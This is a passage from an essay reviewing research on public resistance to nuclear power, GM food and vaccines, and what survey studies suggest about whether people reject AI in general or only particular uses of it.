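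These declines began from a very high level, and in Britain people who see more benefit than risk in vaccination still far outnumber those who see more risk. Childhood vaccines had not changed during the pandemic, so the most likely explanation is that anger about Covid vaccines, and about governments and employers that required them, spread to older vaccines. An objection to one product can therefore become more general.

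### Technophobia as a diagnosis

People have long treated such opposition as an illness. The social psychologist Martin Bauer traced this habit in *Technophobia* (Bauer, 1995) and called the idea misleading. Nineteenth-century doctors had a name for bad reactions to railways, "siderodromophobia". The symptoms described in *Technophobia* include fever after a journey and frenzy at the sight of a passing locomotive. In the United States, some participants in the nuclear debate later spoke of "nuclear phobia".

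In *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power*, Bauer (1995) compares resistance with acute pain. Pain draws a person's attention to a problem and makes them change what they are doing. Bauer argues that resistance does the same for the people who develop a technology. The chapter opens *Resistance to new technology*, a volume he edited to compare nuclear power, information technology and biotechnology.

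Nuclear power provoked mass opposition movements that crossed national borders. Information technology raised fears about unemployment, privacy and social control in the same societies, but resistance to it stayed local, in particular industries and workplaces. A public that disliked technology in general would hardly have marched against reactors and bought home computers. Bauer suggests that resistance differed partly because a country either builds a nuclear plant or doesn't, whereas people can use a computer for some tasks and not others. This gives them many small ways to resist and less need for a movement.

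Bauer said he cared more about the effects of resistance than its causes, which limits what his argument can settle. A protest that started from an irrational fear could still lead engineers to build a safer reactor. The sociologist Ian Welsh also found the volume uneven, writing in his review, *Appeasing the Luddites*, that the essays do "not quite cohere".

From the 1980s, German politicians and employers complained of *Technikfeindlichkeit*, or hostility to technology, and supposed that it was a special weakness of the Germans. *Ist die (deutsche) Öffentlichkeit "technikfeindlich"?* (Hennen, 1994), a report commissioned by the German parliament's office for technology assessment (TAB), reviewed opinion polls and media research to test whether the public really was hostile. TAB's own national survey in 1997 confirmed the earlier results. TAB concluded that people's answers varied too much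 between technologies, and between uses of the same technology, to support talk of a particular German hostility.

The foreword to a 1998 book from the Akademie für Technikfolgenabschätzung, a research academy in Stuttgart, complains that both sides in the debate over German hostility to technology were generalising from impressions. One side treated every sceptical remark as proof of hostility, and the other pointed to how much Germans enjoyed their consumer gadgets. Buying a video recorder is weak evidence of someone's view of nuclear reactors, so the second argument was no better than the first.

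Even after this research, the federal education minister, Annette Schavan, warned in December 2010 that growing hostility to technology endangered Germany's prosperity. Her warning followed large protests against a new underground railway station in Stuttgart and longer running times for nuclear plants. A later review, *Wahrnehmung, Bewertung und die Akzeptabilität von Technik in Deutschland*, again found that Germans approve or disapprove of specific technologies and applications, based on benefits, risks, ethics, regulation and trust. In 2026 acatech found no growth in pessimism about technology, although fewer Germans than before believed that technology could solve humanity's main problems. These findings describe the public as a whole, so they do not rule out a hostile minority.

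### What officials believed about the public

Most of these studies asked the public about technology, but *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) also examined what officials, scientists, companies and campaigners believed about the public. The researchers held 55 focus-group sessions with ordinary citizens in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK in 1998 and 1999. They compared these discussions with their interviews and observations of people involved in GM policy, and listed ten common beliefs about the public that they considered myths.

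One such belief was that opposition came from ignorance. People in policy circles liked to say that 70% of Europeans thought that only GM tomatoes contain genes, but in the 1999 Eurobarometer, 35% gave that wrong answer and another 30% said they didn't know. The focus-group participants knew little about genetics and readily said so, but they mostly asked who needed these products, who had decided to develop them, why nobody had told shoppers before putting them on sale, and who would be responsible if something went wrong.

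Participants relied most on what they knew about how institutions behave. Many mentioned BSE, or mad cow disease, which British ministers had insisted for years was no danger to people who ate beef. Participants described the scandal as typical of how regulators behaved and expected them to handle GM food the same way, whereas officials thought it was what had destroyed the public's trust in regulators. Participants also assumed that nobody could foresee every effect of a new technology. They did not demand zero risk, but they distrusted experts who denied this uncertainty.

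Marris and colleagues agreed with officials that people viewed medical GM products more favourably than GM food, but disagreed about why. Officials thought that consumers were only calculating their personal benefit. Participants also mentioned stricter testing, better information, monitoring after a product goes on sale, and a patient's ability to choose. They distinguished bacteria sealed in a factory tank from plants growing in an open field, so the researchers warned that people might reject GM crops designed to produce medicines.

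Later survey evidence shows more support for such crops than that warning implied. In 2005, Gaskell and colleagues found that about six in ten Europeans approved of them, with more approval than disapproval everywhere except Austria. But the question specified tight regulation, one of the conditions the focus groups had cared about. Medical purpose and good oversight probably both matter, but neither study shows how much each contributes.

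Officials also told Marris and colleagues that people had at first feared trains, cars and vaccines and then got used to them. The researchers replied that the technologies had changed in the meantime. Governments introduced rules for building and driving cars, for example, and some of the original fears, such as pedestrian deaths, came true anyway. If people accepted a technology after its dangers had been reduced, their acceptance is poor evidence that the early objectors were irrational.

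Focus groups show which arguments people use, but not how common each argument is in the population. Participants may also give more respectable reasons than the ones that actually moved them. Marris and colleagues recruited groups they expected to disagree, and were surprised to hear much the same arguments in all five countries. That makes it less likely that a few talkative participants produced the results, though it does not rule out that participants generally found their reasons after forming their opinions.

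The GM dispute left some scientists afraid of the public. Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, studied how they applied its supposed lessons to nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006) uses "folk theory" to mean a generalisation that people use to plan their next move but haven't systematically checked. One such theory, according to *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a Soft Machines blog post on Rip's paper, was that the public greets every new technology with "wow" and later turns to "yuck". Rip called nanotechnologists' fear of a public backlash "nanophobia-phobia". Some expected a film of Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey*, about a swarm of tiny killer robots, to set one off.

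In 2005, surveys in the EU found that optimists about nanotechnology outnumbered pessimists by eight to one, although 42% of people had no opinion. The technology was still popular in 2024. Simons, Zimmer and colleagues (2009) found in *The slings and arrows of communication on nanotechnology* that this favourable opinion was based on hope and fascination, and little knowledge. They thought that news of actual harm could suddenly change it. No such event has yet tested their prediction on a large scale.

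### Objections that outlasted the evidence

Officials who complained of irrational fear were partly right, because some objections survived evidence that should have weakened them. The US National Academies reported in 2016 that no one had found substantial health or environmental problems caused by GM crops after two decades of commercial growing. Yet the share of Americans who considered such crops very or extremely dangerous to the environment rose from 21% in 2000 to 39% in 2018, according to the National Science Foundation. In 2018, 71% of Americans had heard or read little or nothing about GM food, so many of them are unlikely to have weighed the research.

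Offering a better product did not always persuade people either. Gaskell and colleagues gave Europeans five possible reasons for buying GM food, including that it was healthier, had less pesticide residue or was better for the environment. Depending on the country, between about 5% and 55% rejected all five. These people may have disbelieved the promises, as many of Marris and colleagues' participants did, or they may have opposed GM food whatever its benefits, but the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

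Public worries about different risks also tend to rise and fall together. In the American data, fear of nuclear power stations and GM crops roughly tracked concern about polluted rivers, industrial smoke and pesticides. The National Science Foundation infers that people's answers partly reflect a general level of concern about risks from science. That inference is fair, but because river pollution and factory smoke are centuries old, the shared concern looks more like worry about the environment than dislike of innovation.

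Appeals to nature recur in all three disputes. Opponents of nuclear power have called splitting the atom unnatural, and some parents prefer "natural immunity" to a vaccine. In *Text Analyses for Identifying and Mitigating Moral Polarization*, Waldhof (2023) found that opponents of genetically engineered food in Germany appeal to sanctity more often than its supporters do. In Gaskell's 1999 survey, 90% of opponents agreed that GM food threatens the natural order, but so did half of its outright supporters, who evidently did not see this as reason enough to oppose it.

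People use the word "unnatural" for familiar things as well as new ones. Participants in the focus groups applied it to pesticides, fertilisers and even conventional plant breeding. De Kirby and Nordhaus point out that many people see solar panels as natural because they run on sunlight, even though they are made in factories. A preference for the natural could still be a general disposition, and could lead someone to reject a product before considering its merits. But it would differ from a fear of novelty, and the two would lead people to reject different technologies.

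### What carries over to AI

People judge AI, like biotechnology, by its purpose. On acatech's scales, Germans rated AI in medicine and care at 6.4 for usefulness and 5.0 for risk. For private uses of AI, the scores were 4.9 and 6.2, close to those for GM crops. The questions that Marris and colleagues heard about GM food, such as who decided on it and who will be responsible for any harm, also apply to AI. Companies have added AI to search engines and office software without asking their users, much as American exporters shipped GM soya to Europe mixed with ordinary soya.

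The fall in confidence in older vaccines, such as the measles vaccine, may reflect distrust that spread from Covid vaccines. If so, anger about one use of AI, such as fake videos or automated dismissals, could spread to medical uses that share little with it except the name. It could also spread more widely than distrust of vaccines, because "AI" is a much broader label than "vaccine".

AI also differs from these technologies in important ways. The first GM foods offered shoppers almost no benefit, whereas people who use a chatbot can see for themselves what they get from it. Refusing a vaccine can expose other people to a disease, which gives governments a reason to press people to accept it. They rarely have such a reason to press people to use AI. Regulators could study the same reactor designs and crop varieties for decades, but AI developers replace their systems within months, so evidence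 that one system is safe is less useful for judging its successor. Someone who remains wary of AI after being reassured is therefore not necessarily ignoring the evidence.

Bauer's distinction between kinds of choice can be applied to AI. People can use an AI assistant as much or as little as they like, as with a home computer. Whether to build a data centre in a particular town, or to develop machines more capable than any human, is much closer to a yes-or-no choice, as nuclear power was. By this reasoning, organised movements should form around data centres and the most powerful systems, while people who dislike everyday AI should mostly avoid using it without organising against it.

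Earlier worries about computers are in some ways the closest precedent for opposition to AI, since they also concerned jobs, privacy and surveillance. They never produced a movement on the scale of the anti-nuclear one, and most people in the EU now expect information technology to have good effects. But computers took decades to spread through offices, and during that time governments passed data protection laws and workers had some chance to change occupations. If AI spreads faster, people may have less time to adapt and governments less time to deal with their objections, so opposition to AI may not pass as easily.

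## Do the same people reject several technologies?

Psychologists who study distrust of science ask each respondent about several topics, usually vaccines, GM food and climate change, to check whether the same people reject more than one. Climate science is a set of findings, not a technology, and some people may reject it because they like cars and cheap coal power. The correlation between opinions of vaccines and opinions of GM food is therefore the most useful number for judging whether there is a general dislike of innovation.

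### How closely the opinions go together

*The Role of Conspiracist Ideation and Worldviews in Predicting Rejection of Science* (Lewandowsky, Gignac and Oberauer, 2013) surveyed 1,001 Americans through an internet panel, asking each to rate five statements on each of the three topics. It then estimated the correlations between the underlying attitudes, adjusting for randomness in people's answers. *Exploring the Ideological Antecedents of Science Acceptance and Rejection* (Rutjens, Sutton and van der Lee, 2018) used the same statements with 167 people who do small paid tasks online, but did not make that adjustment. The table gives the correlations from both studies.

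| Opinions compared | Lewandowsky and colleagues, 1,001 people | Rutjens, Sutton and van der Lee, 167 people |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and GM food | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Vaccines and climate science | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| GM food and climate science | −0.08 (no clear link) | 0.23 |

Attitudes toward vaccines and GM food are the most closely linked in both studies. The larger survey is stronger evidence because its researchers weighted the sample to resemble the US population.

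With a correlation of 0.39, many people can still reject one technology and accept the other. In the survey by Lewandowsky and colleagues, 38% disagreed that GM food is safe and reliable, while only 7% disagreed that vaccines are. Even if everyone who doubted vaccines also doubted GM food, four in five of those who doubted GM food did not doubt vaccines.

The questionnaire's wording may have produced part of the correlation. Its statements about vaccines and GM food are nearly identical. Both sets call the technology "safe and reliable", and both include a claim that laboratories test it thoroughly. Someone who distrusts laboratory testing, or the companies that pay for it, would reject both claims even if they had no objection to new inventions.

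The link with climate science can reverse when the survey question changes. Rutjens, Sutton and van der Lee also analysed a 2010 survey in which 1,430 US adults rated how dangerous climate change and GM crops are for the environment. People who considered climate change dangerous were more likely to say the same of GM crops, with a correlation of 0.30. Many of those who worried about GM crops therefore agreed with scientists about the climate. A single hostility to science can't easily explain this, but it fits the general concern about the environment that the National Science Foundation found in its own data.

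In *How to distinguish climate sceptics, antivaxxers, and persistent sceptics*, Clulow and Reiner (2024) examined surveys from eight countries, including China, India, Brazil and the United States. In February 2021, most people who were sceptical about climate change or Covid vaccines were sceptical about only one. Distrust of scientists was an important predictor of being sceptical about only one, but a significantly weaker predictor of being sceptical about both. If a general distrust of experts explained the overlap, it should have been a stronger predictor for people who doubted both.

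### Shared causes and separate ones

Another way to look for a general disposition is to check whether the same traits predict scepticism about each topic. For *Science skepticism across 24 countries*, Rutjens, Sengupta and colleagues (2021) surveyed 5,973 people in countries including Australia, Canada, Egypt, Iran and Venezuela. The table shows the change in scepticism, on a scale from 1 to 7, for each extra point on a trait, with the other traits held constant. The estimates exclude China, where the researchers did not ask about spirituality. Results in brackets did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

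| One point more of this trait | Vaccines | GM food | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith in science | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.14 |
| Knowledge of basic science | −0.11 | −0.20 | (−0.04) |
| Concern for moral purity | +0.08 | +0.17 | (−0.01) |
| Spirituality | +0.07 | (+0.04) | (−0.01) |
| Political conservatism | +0.05 | (−0.04) | +0.14 |
| Belief that companies corrupt science | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.08 |
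| Belief that governments corrupt science | +0.04 | (−0.01) | +0.10 |

Only faith in science had a clear effect in the same direction on attitudes to GM food, vaccines and climate change. Rutjens and colleagues measured it with statements such as "Science is the most efficient means of attaining truth". People who think that companies corrupt science were more sceptical of GM food and vaccines, which companies sell, and less sceptical of climate change, where the best-known corporate pressure has come from oil firms casting doubt on the science. Suspicion of government had its largest effect on climate scepticism and no clear effect on opinions of GM food. People who distrust companies or government seem to consider who gains from a scientific claim, so their distrust is selective.

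Political ideology matters even less consistently. In the American survey by Lewandowsky and colleagues, conservatism had a correlation of −0.73 with acceptance of climate science, but almost none with acceptance of vaccines or GM food. So neither conservatives nor liberals in that survey were hostile to technology in general.

Belief in conspiracy theories is a better candidate for a shared cause, but its influence varies widely by topic. Lewandowsky and colleagues asked about six theories, including one that a film studio staged the moon landings. People who believed them were much less likely to accept vaccines (−0.52), but only slightly less likely to accept GM food (−0.13) or climate science (−0.09). If conspiracy belief were the only thing connecting opinions of vaccines and GM food, the correlation between those opinions would be about 0.52 × 0.13, or 0.07. The actual correlation was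 0.39, so most of it must have another source.

Hornsey, Harris and Fielding (2018), in *The Psychological Roots of Anti-Vaccination Attitudes*, tested conspiracy belief and other traits on 5,323 people in 24 countries. Conspiracy belief correlated most strongly with opposition to vaccines (0.33). It explained between 17% and 27% of the variation in opposition in Australia, Canada, Germany, New Zealand, the UK and the United States, but much less in Asia and South America. Reactance was second (0.24). The researchers treated it as a lasting trait and measured it with statements such as "I consider advice from others an intrusion". Disgust at blood and needles was third (0.20), and education made no difference.

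Only some of these traits could extend to AI. A person who resents pressure might refuse both a compulsory vaccine and an AI system that an employer imposes, but a horror of needles is no reason to avoid a chatbot. Hornsey and colleagues asked only about vaccines, so they could not test this. They also warn that doubts about a vaccine may lead to belief in conspiracy theories, rather than the reverse, because someone with doubts may come across those theories when reading about the vaccine online.

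In their data, only 12% of the variation in attitudes to vaccines was between countries, so comparing countries leaves out the other 88%, which was between people living in the same country.

Spirituality has a broader effect than the table suggests. In most of the countries that Rutjens and colleagues studied, people who called themselves spiritual had less faith in science, and lower faith in science predicted scepticism about every topic. *Spiritual skepticism?* (Rutjens and van der Lee, 2020) found that spirituality was the most consistent predictor of scepticism in the Netherlands. Spirituality may make people trust intuition over evidence, which is different from preferring old things to new ones.

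### Tampering with nature

Discomfort with altering the natural world could also lead the same people to reject several technologies. In 2020 the psychologist Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues published a questionnaire that measures this *aversion to tampering with nature*. Respondents say, for example, whether they agree that humans have no right to meddle with the natural environment. Someone with a high score might oppose GM crops, gene editing and plans to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, all for the same reason, but have no objection to new software.

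The 24-country study's measure of moral purity is a rough substitute for a measure of dislike of interfering with nature. One of its three statements is "I would call some acts wrong on the grounds that they are unnatural". People who scored high on it were more sceptical of GM food and vaccines but not of climate science, which would help explain why opinions of GM food and vaccines go together. The effect is modest, with a difference between the lowest and highest possible purity scores of about one point on the seven-point scale for GM food and half a point for vaccines. High scorers were also more likely to reject evolution, so the measure probably reflects a wider moral or religious outlook as well as a dislike of interfering with nature.

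The implications of this aversion for AI are less clear. A program that sorts job applications doesn't alter a plant or a body. But some people consider it unnatural for a machine to hold a conversation or care for a child, and a questionnaire about the environment would not measure that feeling.

### What predicts attitudes to AI

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that a general attitude to technology affects opinions of AI. In spring 2021 the researchers surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 people finishing a graduate course in AI at Georgia Tech, most of whom already worked in technical jobs. Respondents gave their views on AI in general and on its use in predictive policing, the automation of work, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, personalised content and weapons.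 Before asking these questions, the researchers measured four traits, including *techno-scepticism*, a general distrust of or discomfort with new technologies.

Techno-sceptics expected less benefit from AI and were less willing to support its use. This was generally true in all six applications, as we would expect if their views of AI reflected a general attitude to technology.

The trait is broader than a dislike of novelty, though. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured it with four statements. "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies" comes close to a dislike of novelty, and "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable" expresses a more general alarm. But a third is that new technologies are more about profit than about improving people's lives. Someone who distrusts Silicon Valley and admires publicly funded vaccine research could easily agree with that.

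Techno-scepticism can explain only a limited part of what people expect from AI. The full model accounted for 27% of the differences in how much people expected to benefit personally. Without the direct influence of all four traits, leaving factors such as age, education and politics, it accounted for 13%. For expected benefits to society, the figures were 26% and 11%. Techno-scepticism and the other three traits therefore added about 15 percentage points between them.

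People with a general aversion to risk, another of the four traits, were somewhat more supportive of AI once the researchers controlled for the other traits. Older and more conservative Americans were less supportive of AI in general but more supportive of its use in predictive policing and weapons. In the rating model, these age and political differences are interactions between a kind of person and a kind of use, which a single attitude to technology can't explain.

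O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also asked the same people to weigh the risks and benefits of GM food, nuclear power, vaccines, coal-fired power stations and synthetic biology. Their main article compares how the four traits relate to views of each technology, but it does not report whether people who rejected AI also rejected nuclear power or vaccines. That correlation would be the most direct test of a general aversion to innovation.

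In a more recent study, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024, when chatbots were already in wide use. They asked how much people worried about eight possible results of AI, such as faked election videos, robot carers and the loss of a satisfying job. They calculated how much a person's average concern, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed with each extra point on other questions.

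People who favoured precaution were more concerned (+0.22 per point), and people who wanted innovators to have freedom were less concerned (−0.17). These results are weak evidence that a general attitude to innovation affects views of AI, because both survey statements mention AI. The precaution statement was that scientists should understand all possible problems "before releasing more AI applications", and the innovation statement referred to "collateral effects of AI". Both therefore partly measure the attitude they are supposed to explain. A person who fears AI but is enthusiastic about every other new technology would probably agree with the first statement and reject the second.

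The question about trust in science doesn't have this problem, because it never mentions AI. Palm and colleagues asked whether science can overcome almost any problem or whether it replaces old problems with new ones. Each point towards the optimistic answer went with 0.17 points less concern about AI. Other things being equal, the most optimistic people were therefore about one point less concerned on the seven-point scale than the most pessimistic. That difference is modest, and the question measures what people expect science to achieve more than how they feel about new things.

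Support for precaution was also only weakly related to wanting AI to stop. Each extra point of support for precaution lowered support for developing AI further by just 0.07 points, so many people who wanted scientists to be careful must also have wanted them to continue.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI*, found that a lack of enthusiasm for AI in general can counteract a practical reason to want it. They used 2024 Pew Research Center data on how Americans compare AI with human drivers. People who were more enthusiastic about AI in general rated it much higher as a driver. Those who worried about speeding and drunk driving in their area were less enthusiastic about AI in general. But among people who were equally enthusiastic about AI, those with more of these worries rated it slightly higher as a driver. The two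 effects almost cancelled out. The study covers no other technology, so it cannot show whether the general enthusiasm is for AI alone or for new inventions of every kind.

### Three groups in Pew's data

The strongest claim for a general disposition comes from Tingting He (2025). *It's not the AI, it's us* analyzes a Pew survey of 10,260 US adults from November 2021. Pew asked how excited or concerned people would be about AI performing six kinds of task, and about six ways of enhancing human abilities. Tingting He averaged each set of answers and used a computer to group people with similar averages, which produced 2,951 "Skeptics", 4,336 "Cautious" people and 2,639 "Optimists".

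Tingting He then compared the groups' opinions of six technologies. The Skeptics were the most negative about every one, the Optimists the least, and the Cautious in between. We can calculate how much of the difference in people's opinions the three groups account for from the published test statistics.

| Technology | Share of differences explained by group |
|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 19% |
| Robotic exoskeletons | 17% |
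| Computer chips in the brain | 16% |
| Gene editing | 13% |
| Programs that detect false information on social media | 6% |
| Facial recognition | 2% |

The consistent order of the groups is weaker evidence than it appears. The sorting method divides people into groups even when their attitudes vary smoothly. If people who worry about AI tasks also tend to worry about human enhancement, the groups will come out as roughly high, medium and low. Even a weak positive correlation with worry about a third technology will then put the groups in the same order again. Each person also answered questions about only three of the six technologies, so the data cannot show that anyone rejected all six.

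The shares in the table don't support Tingting He's conclusion that resistance comes more from people's dispositions than from the technologies themselves. For driverless cars, about four-fifths of the differences between people lie within the groups. For facial recognition, almost all do, so a person's general level of worry is a very poor predictor of whether they object to it. Opinions of the police may matter more, which would fit the finding that older and more conservative Americans favour AI in policing.

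The table also suggests that an aversion to tampering with nature is not the main common cause. Gene editing and brain chips alter the body, yet the groups differed most over driverless cars, which do not alter anything natural. The test is imperfect, though, because half of the questions used to form the groups were about AI, which driverless cars use.

Pew also asked half of the sample about the effect of technology on society in general. The three groups explain about 11% of the differences in those answers, compared with 29% of the differences in whether people felt more excited or more concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. Attitudes to AI are therefore connected to attitudes to technology, but far from identical to them.

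### How large could a general trait be?

If one trait affects opinions of two technologies equally and nothing else connects those opinions, the correlation between them equals the share of the variation in each that the trait explains. By this reasoning, the correlation of 0.39 between American attitudes to vaccines and GM food means that such a trait could explain at most about 39% of the variation in each.

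Such a trait would be noticeable in everyday life. If attitudes follow a bell curve, nearly four in ten people in the fifth of the population most sceptical of vaccines would also be in the most sceptical fifth for GM food, compared with two in ten if the attitudes were unrelated. Critics may therefore be right that they keep meeting the same opponents in different disputes, even though most of the strongest opponents of one technology are not among the strongest opponents of the other.

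But 39% is too high an estimate for dislike of innovation, because conspiracy belief, distrust of companies, concern about purity and the nearly identical wording of the questions also contribute to the correlation between the two opinions. Vaccines and GM food are also both biological products that people take into their bodies, so they may have more in common with each other than either has with AI.

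For AI the figures are lower. The groups in the Pew data explain between 2% and 19% of the differences in opinion about particular technologies, and the four traits that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured add about 15 percentage points. These figures probably understate somewhat how much a general trait explains, because sorting people into three groups loses information and a single survey answer is a noisy measure of what someone thinks. But the Pew groups are based partly on opinions of AI, which exaggerates how much a general attitude to technology explains.

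A general attitude to technology probably accounts for between a tenth and a quarter of the differences in how Americans view AI. Dislike of novelty can explain only part of this share, because the measures also pick up distrust of companies and pessimism about science. The estimate relies mostly on data from 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. Since then, experience may have weakened the link by giving people opinions about AI itself. The link may instead have strengthened if AI has become what people think of when a pollster says "technology".

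## Which uses of AI do people accept, and which do they reject?

People's general attitudes to technology explain less than half of their disagreement about AI. Much of the rest could depend on what an AI system does, which researchers can test by asking people about particular uses. Many people who say AI worries them still want it for certain tasks.

### General concern and particular uses

In June 2025, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues asked 5,023 US adults in a Pew survey about AI in general and about particular uses (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). Half said the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% felt both equally. The researchers also asked how big a role AI should play in ten areas. The table gives the results for eight of them.

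| Area | AI should play at least a small role |
|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 74% |
| Searching for financial crimes | 70% |
| Searching for fraud in benefit claims | 70% |
| Developing new medicines | 66% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 61% |
| Providing mental health support | 46% |
| Selecting people for a jury | 33% |
| Deciding how to govern the country | 27% |

People rejected AI most firmly in the other two areas, which were more personal. Two-thirds (66%) said it should play no role at all in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73% said the same about advising people on their faith in God.

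Many people must have given different answers for different uses. Since 74% of Americans accept AI in weather forecasting and 73% reject it in religious advice, at least 47% do both. By the same reasoning, at least 24% of Americans, or nearly half of those who are more concerned than excited about AI, are concerned in this way and still want it to help forecast the weather. The remaining 26% either rejected AI in weather forecasting or were unsure, so no more than 26% can reject all ten uses. That limit is close to the 27% who would not let AI help them with day-to-day activities at all.

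Support for "at least a small role" includes people who want AI to do very little, though. In each of the ten areas, no more than about a third of Americans wanted AI to play a big role, and only 13% would let it help them a lot in daily life. People can also welcome better forecasts without wanting more AI in their own lives, so the worried answers to the general question are consistent with the favourable ones about weather and medicine.

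Some of these opinions varied with education much more than others. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 85% wanted AI to help develop medicines, compared with 52% of those with a high school diploma or less. But majorities at every level of education rejected AI as a judge of love. In the rating model, this is another interaction between person and use.

Kennedy and colleagues asked the 57% of people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common reason (27%) was that AI erodes human skills and connections. Fewer mentioned false information (18%), losing control of AI (17%) or crime and other malicious uses (11%). The worry about skills comes closest to an objection to AI as such, since relying on a machine for almost any task could make a person worse at it. But people expect more harm to some abilities than to others. Half thought AI would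 make people worse at forming meaningful relationships and only 5% thought better, while opinion on problem-solving was more evenly split (38% worse, 29% better).

General concern has barely changed since then and was at 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), which uses the same survey of 3,488 adults, reports wide differences even within medicine. Only 12% wanted AI to have no role in translating for patients, compared with 46% for decisions on insurance claims. Most of those open to AI translation wanted a person to do a final review, and just 5% of adults would let AI decide insurance claims alone.

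Yam and colleagues asked people about AI in their own care, and 60% said they were uncomfortable with its use in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% said they were comfortable. A pollster would conclude from that question alone that Americans dislike medical AI, but would reach the opposite conclusion by asking only about translation.

### One hundred applications

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) listed 100 uses of AI, since ten would be too few to show what the accepted ones have in common. Half came from private life and half from organisations such as companies, courts and hospitals. They recruited 600 US adults online, matching the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and kept 589 after excluding those who failed attention checks, answered too quickly or looked like bots. Each person rated 12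 uses, picked at random from one half of the list, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral.

The average ratings ranged from 1.31, for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear bombs, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy. Thanking an assistant is one of 20 items on the list that describe ways of treating AI rather than uses of it. People also found it acceptable, at 5.24, for an organisation to shut down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing. Among the 80 uses, the highest rating was 5.88. The table shows a selection, along with how much experience people reported of each use on a scale from 1 to 5.

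| Use of AI | Acceptability (1–7) | Experience (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with office tasks such as emails | 5.88 | 3.78 |
| Managing and ordering a household's groceries | 5.74 | 1.82 |
| Assisting people with cognitive disabilities | 5.62 | 1.61 |
| Handling customer service without a human | 5.12 | 3.87 |
| Helping to discover drugs | 4.89 | 1.60 |
| Monitoring employees' productivity | 4.56 | 2.45 |
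| Merging with a person to restore lost physical abilities | 4.36 | 1.29 |
| Replacing a worker because AI is more efficient | 3.68 | 2.40 |
| Driving a car with no human on board | 3.43 | 1.34 |
| Giving medical advice without a professional | 2.98 | 2.20 |
| Hiring staff without human review | 2.73 | 2.31 |
| Merging with a person to enhance their thinking | 2.70 | 1.42 |
| Having a romantic relationship with a person, as a robot | 1.89 | 1.05 |
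| Sentencing criminals without human review | 1.85 | 1.27 |
| Deciding whether to launch nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 1.25 |

Of the 80 uses, 51 scored below the neutral point, 26 above it and three exactly on it. These counts depend on which uses were listed, so they don't show that Americans reject about two-thirds of what AI can do. Eriksson and colleagues started from uses that AI researchers considered consequential, and many items on the final list leave the decision to AI, with phrases such as "without human review". A list of spelling checkers and route planners would have scored much higher.

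Differences between the applications accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, which shows that people broadly agree on which uses are worse. It doesn't show that the use matters less than the person, because the other 63.3% combines differences between people, interactions between person and use, and noise, which the published results don't separate. The 36.7% also can't be compared directly with the estimate of a tenth to a quarter for a general attitude to technology, because that estimate covers only differences between people.

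At first sight, people seem to reject some uses of AI because those uses are unfamiliar. In the ratings, the applications that people had more experience of were also more acceptable, with correlations of about 0.7 within each of the three categories (private uses, organisational uses and ways of treating AI).

But the exceptions are hard to reconcile with it. Few respondents had any experience of AI that orders groceries, assists people with disabilities or helps to discover drugs, yet they approved of all three. They had more often encountered AI that hires staff or gives medical advice, and they disapproved of both. The two items about merging a person with AI are the strongest evidence, because both would be equally unfamiliar to almost everyone. People accepted the merger when it restored an ability lost to injury or illness (4.36) and rejected it when it improved a healthy mind (2.70).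 Europeans similarly accepted medicines from modified bacteria but opposed GM food.

### What the rejected uses have in common

Eriksson and colleagues also asked people to tick which of five descriptions fitted each application: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or likely to make people less accountable. They had chosen the five from a longer list of 12 in a pilot study, because those five best predicted whether people found an application acceptable. For each application they then calculated the share of respondents who ticked each description, and worked out the combination of shares that came closest to the average acceptability ratings. For the 40 uses by organisations, the result was:

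**predicted rating = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability**

Each quality is measured as the share of people who ticked it, from 0 to 1. The table applies the equation to a use that people accept, detecting fraud in financial transactions, and one they reject, deciding criminal sentences without human review.

| | Fraud: share who ticked it | Fraud: points | Sentencing: share who ticked it | Sentencing: points |
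|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 5.92 | | 5.92 |
| Risky | 0.33 | −0.54 | 0.91 | −1.49 |
| Creates benefit | 0.67 | +0.70 | 0.20 | +0.21 |
| Dishonest | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.39 | −0.89 |
| Unnatural | 0.17 | −0.45 | 0.50 | −1.31 |
| Reduces accountability | 0.21 | −0.21 | 0.62 | −0.61 |
| **Predicted rating** | | **5.36** | | **1.83** |
| **Actual rating** | | **5.60** | | **1.85** |

Both predictions are close, although the researchers used these two applications, along with 38 others, to fit the equation, so neither is a true forecast. (The points for fraud add up to 5.35 because of rounding.)

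Risk accounts for a little over a quarter of the gap between the two uses, and unnaturalness and dishonesty each account for almost as much. If the equation described causes, convincing everyone that a sentencing program carried no risk would raise its rating by 1.49 points to 3.32, and people would still find it unacceptable. Many people evidently also object to a machine acting as a judge, even if it never errs.

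The weights differ in private life, where perceived benefit matters most (+2.72) and reduced accountability hardly matters (−0.11). This makes sense if people think a company or court owes them an explanation for its decisions, while someone who lets AI plan a party is accountable mainly to the guests.

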